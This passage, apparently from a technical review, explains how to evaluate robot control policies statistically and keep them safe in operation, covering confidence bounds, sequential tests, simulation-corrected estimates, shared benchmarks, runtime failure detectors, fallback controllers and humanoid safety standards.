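| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 2,995 trials would take about 120 hours for one policy on one task at 25 trials an hour, the pace of the evaluation mentioned earlier.

Reporting a mean plus or minus its standard error hides this uncertainty when all trials end the same way, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 100.0% with a standard error of 0.0 for a vision-language-action policy called $\pi_{0.5}$, tested 25 times on placing a mug on a coaster. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for 25 successes in 25 trials is 89%.

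Repeating the same few starting positions also makes a test record look stronger than it is. If a policy always succeeds from 90% of starting positions and always fails from the rest, 50 trials from 50 random positions would have a 0.5% chance of showing no failures. With only five random positions and ten trials from each, that chance would be 59%.

### Long tasks

If a task has 50 stages and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, the robot completes the task with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. For the robot to complete 90% of runs, each stage would have to succeed 99.8% of the time. Supporting that success rate for a single stage takes about 1,420 trials without a failure.

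Retrying failed stages can greatly increase the completion rate. If the robot detects every failed stage and a second attempt also succeeds 99% of the time, it completes 99.5% of runs. If half of the failures rule out a second attempt because the object has broken or rolled away, it completes 78% of runs.

Correlation between failures can raise or lower the completion rate. Suppose a task has 50 stages and each succeeds 99% of the time. If all the failures occur in the same 1% of runs, for instance when sunlight blinds the camera, the robot completes 99% of runs. If no run contains more than one failure, it completes only 50%.

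Developers often test each stage of a task from a clean start, which can greatly overestimate how often the robot completes the whole task, because errors compound. Suppose each stage of a 50-stage task succeeds 99% of the time from a clean start, but only 95% of the time from the slightly displaced state in which the previous stage leaves the robot. The robot then completes only about 8% of runs. Testing complete runs avoids this problem. Twenty successful runs in a row support a success rate of at least 86% for the whole task, at 95% confidence, regardless of how the stages affect each other.

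### Fair comparisons between policies

Developers more often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. Someone who knows which policy is running may unintentionally place the object more favourably for one policy or score its near misses more generously. If the old policy ran on Monday and the new one on Friday, a change in lighting or a worn gripper could also explain the result.

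The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes a protocol that guards against both problems. The evaluator sets up one starting position, runs every policy from it in random order, and then moves to the next. The evaluator doesn't know which policy is running, and puts the objects back in place by matching the camera image to an overlay of the desired scene. Each policy ran 50 times per task and condition.

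*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same design and notes that this spreads gradual changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention about equally over the policies. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends defining success in detail before the trials. It also recommends having different people give the demonstrations and run the evaluation, because people who recorded the demonstrations know how to set up the scene so that the robot does well.

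Scoring errors limit what even a large test can show. At Toyota, separate reviewers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time fails in only 1% of runs, so a claim of 99% reliability needs more careful scoring.

### Stopping early without false alarms

An evaluator who finds no clear difference after 20 trials per policy, then runs 10 more and repeats an ordinary statistical test, has a higher risk of a false positive than one who tests only once. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator applies a test with a 5% error rate after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

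A sequential test allows for repeated looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues developed one called N-SCORE, which *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents. It keeps a running total of evidence $X$ that the new policy is better. The total starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the evaluator updates it:

$$X_{n+1} = \big(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big)\,X_n$$

Here $r$ is each policy's score between 0 and 1, and $\xi$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a single pair counts. The evaluator may adjust $\xi$ using earlier trials but not the current pair. The evaluator stops testing and concludes that the new policy is better when $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for an error rate of $\alpha=5\%$.

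If the new policy is no better, each update multiplies $X$ by at most 1 on average. Since $X$ starts at 1, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can check after every trial. With $\xi=0.5$, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and eight such pairs take $X$ past 20 if no pair has the opposite result. With $\xi=1$, five are enough, but a single pair in which only the old policy succeeds sets $X$ to zero permanently.

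STEP, a method that Snyder and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more efficient when trials are scored only as success or failure, but it requires evaluators to set a maximum number of trials in advance. The researchers tested it on recorded hardware trials. In towel folding, one checkpoint succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later one in 92%, and STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. For two policies that placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, STEP did not establish which was better after 100 trials of each. By the standard formula, detecting a real gap of that size with 80% probability takes about 490 trials per policy.

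Partial credit can shorten a test because it distinguishes a near miss from a robot that never moved. In a reanalysis of Toyota's comparison of two policies on five real tasks, STEP needed 376 of the 500 available trials using only success or failure, while N-SCORE needed 286 using the share of the task completed.

A policy can make more progress on a task on average but complete it less often. In RoboColosseum's task of putting a towel in a basket, LingBot-VLA v2 had a slightly higher progress score than GR00T N1.7 (80% against 76%) but succeeded less often (36% against 56%). A developer should therefore decide before testing whether progress or success matters.

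### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Simulated runs can also reduce the number of real trials needed, even if the simulator is biased. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) introduced SureSim, which applies a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to robots. It uses simulation to predict the outcome of each real trial, and corrects the predictions with a small number of paired real and simulated trials.

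The developer draws $n+N$ test environments at random, where an environment is a particular object in a particular position, and runs the policy in a simulated copy of each. The developer then picks $n$ of the environments at random and runs the policy there on the real robot too. If $f_i$ is the simulated score and $Y_i$ the real one, the estimate of the policy's real average score is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{paired}} (Y_i-f_i)$$

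The first term is the simulated average. The second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials, and it removes the simulator's bias.

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of several thousand simulated environments. In the 50 environments that also have real trials, it succeeds 41 times in simulation and 34 times on the robot. The mean paired difference is $(34-41)/50=-0.14$, so the estimated real success rate is $0.80-0.14=0.66$. The real trials alone would give 0.68. The paired environments seem to have been slightly easier than average, since the simulated success rate was 82% in them and 80% overall, and the estimate of 0.66 adjusts for that.

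The uncertainty depends on how often the simulated and real outcomes differ in individual trials. If the simulator wrongly predicted success in seven of the 50 pairs and was right in the rest, a rough 95% interval is 0.66 ± 0.10. If it wrongly predicted nine successes and two failures, the mean difference is still −0.14, but the interval widens to ± 0.12. The 50 real trials alone give ± 0.13, so in the second case thousands of simulations barely narrow the interval.

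These rough intervals rely on an approximation that can fail with few trials. SureSim instead uses a betting rule much like N-SCORE's. The rule bets against each possible value of the true average and excludes the value if the winnings pass a threshold. The remaining values form the interval, which contains the true average with at least the stated confidence for any number of trials. An inaccurate simulator makes the interval wider but doesn't weaken this guarantee.

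The guarantee holds only if scores have fixed limits, such as 0 and 1, and all the environments, including those that exist only in simulation, are independent draws from the distribution the developer cares about.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a Franka arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and took the extra simulated objects from an existing collection. They averaged each simulated score over many slightly different starting positions to reduce noise. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated objects, the 90% interval for one policy narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval that narrow by more than 25%. For a second policy, a fine-tuned version of the general-purpose model $\pi_0$, the reduction was over 20%.

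The extra objects are a weak point. The $\pi_0$ policy's average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones, so the formula lowers the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. This correction is right if the 120 real objects happened to be easy ones, but if the collection of 3D models is harder than the objects in real kitchens, it is an error that the interval doesn't cover. The researchers acknowledge that no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

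### When simulation narrows the interval

With plentiful simulation, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier. Its variance per trial is

$$\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the real and simulated scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across trials. Real trials alone have a variance of $\sigma_Y^2$. If the two variances are equal, the rectifier's is $2\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho)$, which is smaller only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.5.

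The experiments fit this condition. The correlation was about 0.7 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second, and SureSim helped with both. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the $\pi_0$ policy's average real score rose to 0.98 and the correlation fell to about −0.05. The rectifier's variance was then twice that of the real scores, and simulation gave no benefit. This is discouraging for anyone close to deployment, because once a policy rarely fails, simulation helps only if it can predict which few trials will fail.

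The correlations in the last section can't substitute for $\rho$, because most of them compare average scores across policies or tasks. Those averages can match perfectly while $\rho$ is zero, if each policy's simulated failures occur in different trials from its real ones. In the 600 WALL-SS pairs, the correlation across combinations of task and checkpoint was 0.93, while the correlation across individual trials works out at about 0.76. Even 0.76 is probably higher than the value for one policy on one task, because it also reflects differences in difficulty between tasks.

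Giving the simulated scores less weight can help when the correlation is weak. With the best weight, the variance is $\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)$, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a quarter. But the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few real trials. When Badithela and colleagues tested such a method on artificial data with a known average, its intervals sometimes missed that average more often than they should have.

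### Failures too rare to observe

If a robot fails once in 30,000 runs, neither real trials nor ordinary simulation will reveal much about the failure. Importance sampling makes the rare conditions common in simulation and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of a condition $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulation, each failure counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

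$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]$$

Suppose a walking robot receives one random push per run, the push strength follows a bell curve, and the robot falls if the push is more than 4 standard deviations above the average. It will fall in about 3 of every 100,000 runs. If the developer raises the average simulated push to 4 standard deviations above the original average, half the runs end in a fall, and the developer can estimate the original fall probability from 1,000 runs with a standard error of about 7% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need about seven million runs to be as precise.

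That 7% describes only the sampling error within the simulator. If real pushes vary 10% more than the simulated ones, the true probability is more than four times as high as the estimate. If the real robot falls at 3.5 standard deviations instead of 4, it is about seven times as high. Everyday recordings contain too few strong pushes to reveal either mistake. Badithela and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that used importance sampling to test self-driving software, because a simulation is unlikely to match the real distribution of environments.

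Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for failures instead of estimating their probability. A search program, often using reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances at each step of a simulation. It is rewarded for making the system fail and penalized for using unlikely disturbances, so it tends to find the most probable failures. Finding no failures is only weak evidence that the system is safe, and which failures count as probable depends on the simulator's assumptions.

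A developer can check some of the simulator's results for rare conditions by deliberately creating those conditions on hardware, for example by repeating the earlier push test on a real robot in a harness. Estimating how often such pushes occur in use requires separate records from the places where the robot will work.

### Conditions outside the test

All these intervals apply only to the conditions that the trials sampled. In Snyder and colleagues' STEP experiments, one policy was tested on cleaning up a spill with two sets of objects. With the kind of towel and mug it had seen in training, it succeeded in 80% of 50 trials, which supports a success rate of at least 68% with those objects. With a checkered towel and a taller mug, it succeeded in 28% of trials.

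If a robot succeeds 99% of the time under the tested conditions but spends 10% of its working time under other conditions, its overall success rate could be as low as 89%. More trials under the original conditions would not change that. The remedy is to draw test conditions from the places where the robot will work, and to test important but rare conditions separately. An interval estimated from the trials also applies only to the exact policy tested, and no longer holds after retraining or a change to the low-level controller.

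### Testing on shared robots

Few laboratories can reproduce a wide range of homes and workplaces, so several groups now share real robots. One approach is to standardize the test. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes an online service that runs policies on real machines, and *RoboDojo* (2026) fixes the workspace, the lighting and the way people reset the scene. Standardizing the test makes comparisons more precise but narrows the range of conditions they apply to.

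*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets conditions vary instead. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and scenes, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The first study collected 612 such comparisons of seven policies. RoboArena's leaderboard uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength $\theta$ and assumes that policy $i$ beats policy $j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)})$. Fitting the strengths always produces a complete ranking, even when the data can't separate the policies.

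In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) reanalysed RoboArena's data with a sequential test for ranking many policies. The test limits the chance of any wrong ordering to 10% and leaves policies tied if the evidence can't separate them. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so each pair can use only part of the 10%. When the test settles one pair, it passes that pair's share to the others. In one case, this roughly halved the number of trials compared with keeping the shares fixed.

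It is easy to read too much into a full ranking that has no measure of uncertainty. After 5,106 runs, the leaderboard's method ranked all seven policies from first to last, while AnyRank could not separate the top five. The leaderboard's method had ordered some of those five differently after fewer runs. In a smaller comparison of four policies, it ranked PG-Diff first after 1,200 runs, but AnyRank later placed $\pi_0$-FAST above PG-Diff using all the data. Not every disagreement between the two methods is an error, because the leaderboard uses evaluators' preferences and AnyRank uses average progress.

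AnyRank can also use a simulator's ranking to allocate its error allowance and choose which policies to run next, without weakening its guarantee. The benefit was small even with a good simulator. In a towel-folding test, using the ranking reduced the number of real trials needed from 204 to 195.

RoboColosseum is the largest of these efforts so far. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, parks, food courts and factories. They tested five vision-language-action policies and three general-purpose AI models on several types of robot. The main ranking accounts for difficulty by assuming that a policy of ability $\theta$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $\beta$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)})$. Two failures on the same task therefore count as evidence that the task is hard, whereas they would count only as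 a tie in a simple preference comparison.

The general-purpose models were competitive with the specialized policies, but none of the eight systems succeeded more than 13% of the time in any task category. The success rate over all systems was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

To check the rankings, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For two types of robot, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For the SO-101, a low-cost arm, the figure was 59%, compared with 50% expected by chance. This split-half test is a better check than their finding that about 1,100 comparisons recover 90% of the final ordering, because the final ordering is itself based partly on those comparisons.

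A policy's leaderboard rank is also a poor guide to how well it will perform after a developer adapts it. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the five specialized policies on 100 demonstrations per task, $\pi_{0.5}$ moved from last to first on the Franka arm. For the three types of robot with both leaderboard and fine-tuned results, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.4 to 0.2. The tasks and the starting versions of the policies also differed, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause. A developer can use shared tests to choose which policies to try, but still needs trials of the adapted policy at the site where it will work.

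## Detecting and containing growing errors in operation

A robot keeps changing after its pre-deployment trials, as motors heat up, gears wear, payloads vary, and software updates alter timing. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) notes that continuous factory work puts heavy demands on durability, heat management and component life, and that dust and reflections can disrupt perception. *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026), a company-written article from the farm-robot maker Burro, says simulation had not predicted sensor interference or changing greenhouses.

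Such changes can use up most of a stability margin before anyone notices. Take the earlier unstable system with a motor of strength $b$, so that $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+b\,u_t$, and the rule $u_t=-0.3x_t$. Each step multiplies a deviation by $1.1-0.3b$. At full strength ($b=1$), a deviation halves in about 3 steps. If heat or a heavier load reduces $b$ to 0.5, this takes about 14 steps, but the robot still recovers and may pass a test of average performance. If $b$ falls below $1/3$, deviations grow.

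An operator can catch this kind of drift by recording how long ordinary disturbances take to fade and taking the robot out of service when that time lengthens. A software update can add delay all at once, without this gradual warning. The rule $u=-1.5x$ from the delay example fails with 13 milliseconds of extra delay, so the delay and push tests need repeating after every update.

### How much time a monitor has

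If an error grows by 10% per step at 50 Hz, it goes from 1 to 10 centimetres in 24 steps, or just under half a second. In general, let $e_{\text{alarm}}$ be the error at which a monitor can first recognize the problem and $e_{\max}$ the largest error from which the robot can still recover. With a growth factor $a$ and a control step of $\Delta t$, the response is in time only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{recover}} \;<\; \Delta t\,\frac{\ln(e_{\max}/e_{\text{alarm}})}{\ln a}$$

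Here $t_{\text{recover}}$ is the time until the recovery action stops the growth. If the monitor doesn't recognize the error until it reaches 5 centimetres, only 0.15 seconds remain, which is too short for a person to take over. Halving the smallest error that the monitor can recognize adds only another 0.15 seconds.

Errors also grow while the detector is computing. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured 1.45 seconds per check for STAC, a detector that samples 256 action sequences and compares them with the previous prediction. At 50 steps per second, an error growing by 10% per step would become about a thousand times as large in that time. Their own detector, FAIL-Detect, took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds, in which the same error would grow by about 20%. If the detector runs only when the policy does, a policy that executes eight actions before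 its next observation adds up to 0.16 seconds of delay.

Many manipulation failures develop more slowly than failures in walking. An arm that has missed its grasp may hover for several seconds, so even a slow detector can help. A walking robot needs a faster check, usually on measured quantities such as body tilt.

### Turning a signal into an alarm

FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs. In its best version, a network learns to map observations from those runs to Gaussian noise. It tends to map unfamiliar observations to unusually long vectors, so the vector's squared length serves as the warning score.

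The developer then needs to set the detector's threshold, and can do so by applying conformal prediction to held-out successful runs. In the simplest version, the developer records the highest score in each of 19 such runs and uses the largest as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. FAIL-Detect varies the threshold over the run because some phases of a task normally produce higher scores.

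This guarantee limits false alarms over a whole successful run but not missed failures, because the calibration uses no failed runs. At a 5% false-alarm rate per run, a robot that completes 60 tasks an hour would average three false alarms an hour.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector that reads the internal features of a vision-language-action policy and adds less than a millisecond per check. It is trained on both successful and failed runs from several tasks so that it can also work on new tasks. FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are widely scattered, because either sign alone can occur in a successful run.

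Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), raises an alarm when either of its two detectors is triggered. One detects erratic actions, and the other uses a vision-language model to detect when a robot is moving consistently but making no progress. Using both covers more types of failure than using one, but can also produce more false alarms. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the consequences of a proposed action and estimates its risk before the robot executes it.

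### Detection rates, false alarms and lead time

FIPER detected 92% of failures across three simulated and two real tasks, on average 30% of the way through the episode. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failures and successes it classified correctly, was 78%. These figures imply that it raised false alarms in about 36% of successful runs, although the researchers had set thresholds for rates of 1 to 10%. The tests included altered objects and starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Each real task also had only ten calibration runs, too few for the simple method above to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%.

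Xu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot, using the best version of the score in each setting. A developer choosing one version in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. When they crumpled the towel the robot had to fold, or replaced a familiar towel with a green one, thresholds set under the original conditions sometimes flagged almost every run, including successful ones. Recalibrating helped, but it required collecting successful runs in the new setting.

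A monitor's calibration therefore goes out of date just as the policy's test results do. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding runs with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data. On a real arm, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for the policy $\pi_0$ and from 0.75 to 0.81 for $\pi_0$-FAST. But failures were so common in these tests that raising an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73 for $\pi_0$ and 0.77 for $\pi_0$-FAST. By this measure, the improved detector for $\pi_0$ was still worse than an alarm in every run.

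Lead time is harder to measure, because most datasets record only whether a run failed. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through simulated runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task. They trained a detector using these labels for a small share of the runs. At its most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of failure, but these averages don't show how many alarms came in time. On new tasks, the method separated normal from failing moments much better than SAFE for $\pi_0$, but slightly worse for OpenVLA.

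### Testing a monitor together with its response

An early, correct alarm is useful only if the robot can do something about the failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation by saving the complete state of the simulator and the policy throughout each run. They restored each saved state several times and either let the policy continue or ran a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, sometimes released its object, and backed away before the policy resumed. The last state from which the robot still succeeded at least half the time marks the deadline for an alarm.

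They examined 66 failures of the policy OpenVLA-OFT. When the policy simply continued, only 14 runs contained any state that met this standard. With the scripted recovery, 33 did, and their typical deadline was step 64 of 220. A monitor for lack of movement raised its alarms at step 133 on average. In 32 of the 66 runs, neither response ever met the standard, so no monitor could have saved those runs by triggering either one. The recovery script also did harm in some tests. With a deliberately weakened policy, it cut the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

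The researchers also calculated how many false alarms an operator can afford if every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures detected, $S$ the cost saved by stopping a failed run early, and $F$ the cost of interrupting a successful run, including the new attempt. Stopping pays off only if the false-alarm rate is below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{F}$$

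If a reset is counted as a loss equal to ten typical successful runs, the movement monitor gives a net benefit only when its false-alarm rate is below a threshold, $f^*$, of 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.3%. Even for a detector that recognized every failure at the first step, the threshold would have been only about 3%. A SAFE-style detector set for a 5% false-alarm rate produced 26.5% on held-out tasks. None of the monitors gave a clear net benefit for the two strong policies, and a simple timer that stopped the robot at step 168 did better than the movement monitor.

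This result depends on how serious a failure is. All the failures in the study were timeouts, which wasted time but broke nothing. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and each alarm came early enough to prevent it, the movement monitor's break-even rate would rise to about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. On policies that failed more often, the SAFE-style detector did give a net benefit in three of six tests.

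A developer should test the alarm and the response as one system, using new objects and lighting as well as deliberate faults such as added delay or payload. The developer should also compare the monitor with a plain timer, and report both the false-alarm rate on runs not used to set the threshold and the share of alarms raised early enough for the response to work.

### Switching to a simpler controller

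Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to let engineers use a complex controller without proving it correct. A high-performance controller, here the learned policy, normally runs the machine. Engineers prove that a simpler backup controller can recover the machine from every state in a certain region. A small switching program checks the state at every step and switches to the backup before the machine can leave that region.

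The switch must allow for the worst action the policy could take before the handover finishes. In the earlier system $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$, with the motor limited to 0.05, the rule $u=-0.3x$ recovers from any deviation below 0.5. Suppose the learned policy fails by pushing at full force in the wrong direction. The table shows the largest deviation at which the switch can still act in time.

| Handover delay | Largest safe deviation |
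|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 1 step (20 ms) | 0.41 |
| 3 steps (60 ms) | 0.25 |
| 5 steps (100 ms) | 0.12 |
| 7 steps (140 ms) | 0.01 |
| 8 steps (160 ms) | None |

With a delay of eight steps, the robot can move beyond recovery before the fallback takes over, even if it was exactly at the target when the policy began to fail. The switch should act earlier than the table requires, to allow for sensor and model errors. It should also return control to the policy only when the robot is well inside the safe region, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly.

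This switch doesn't need to identify why the policy is failing, which is its main advantage over a learned failure detector. However, the proof has the same limits as any certificate, and switching may not help if the fallback uses the same faulty sensor as the policy.

### When stopping causes a fall

For a robot arm bolted to the floor, the fallback can be as simple as cutting the power and letting brakes hold the joints. The same action makes a two-legged robot fall. Even a rigid body with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above its feet would tip from a lean of 1 degree to 10 degrees in about 0.9 seconds, and a robot whose knees lose power can go down faster. Braking the joints doesn't prevent the fall, because a robot in mid-step needs to move its feet to stay up.

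A balancing robot therefore has to reach a stable posture before it switches off. Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, as Tangermann (2026) describes in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Kneeling lowers the body and gives it a wider base. The descent still needs power, working sensors and a controller, so engineers have to test it under the faults that might trigger it. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, advises industrial teams to define approved exit states for autonomous robots in advance. A robot carrying a heavy box or standing on stairs may need a different exit state from one on an empty floor.

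### Reliability in the field

Most public data on robots at work comes from the companies that make them. Figure, a humanoid maker, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in over 1,250 hours of operation. Those totals show sustained use but not a failure rate, because they don't include how often a person had to step in. At a 99% success rate per part, the robots would have failed about 900 times.

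Figure said the forearm was the most common hardware failure because constant motion strained the wrist's cables and a circuit board, parts it removed from its next model. This was mechanical wear rather than a policy error, and a short trial before deployment could easily have missed it. RoboColosseum's blind comparisons are better evidence about the policies, since the operators recorded failures as well as successes. But its low success rates came from general-purpose policies on varied tasks, and a robot that repeats one task in a factory should do much better.

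One failure of timing occurred in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle with automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict her path.

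Uber's automated driving system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency action to reduce false alarms, which left 0.2 seconds. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking could have served as an independent fallback, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. The same timing condition applies even though the car was not controlled by a single learned policy, because the pause used up most of the time for recovery.

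### Safety standards in late 2026

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. Its two parts, which cover the robot and its integration into a workplace, require a risk assessment and evidence that the protective measures work, such as tests, measurements and design reviews. Safety functions like an emergency stop must typically have a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. Showing that by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, so manufacturers calculate the probability from component data, redundancy and self-checks. This evidence covers the safety functions, not how often a learned policy makes mistakes.

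In proposing a new standard, ISO explained that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. The resulting project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, where national bodies comment on the text. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028.

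According to its public summary, the draft covers all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, but the summary contains no pass criteria for falls or recovery. The draft excludes robots in homes and public places. A revised ISO 13482 was in its approval phase in June 2026.

China has moved faster on measurable requirements. Its market regulator approved six national standards for humanoid robots in 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). They take effect on 1 April 2027. An interview in Beijing Daily, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), gives some of the figures. Robots must update their body-state measurements at least 200 times a second, compute whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, and succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects. The recommended top speed near people is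 0.5 metres per second.

These are minimum capabilities, as one of the drafters says in the interview. A robot with a 90% grasp rate still fails one grasp in ten, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres during a half-second response. A controller that meets the 20-millisecond limit may still be unstable, since some controllers fail with a shorter delay.
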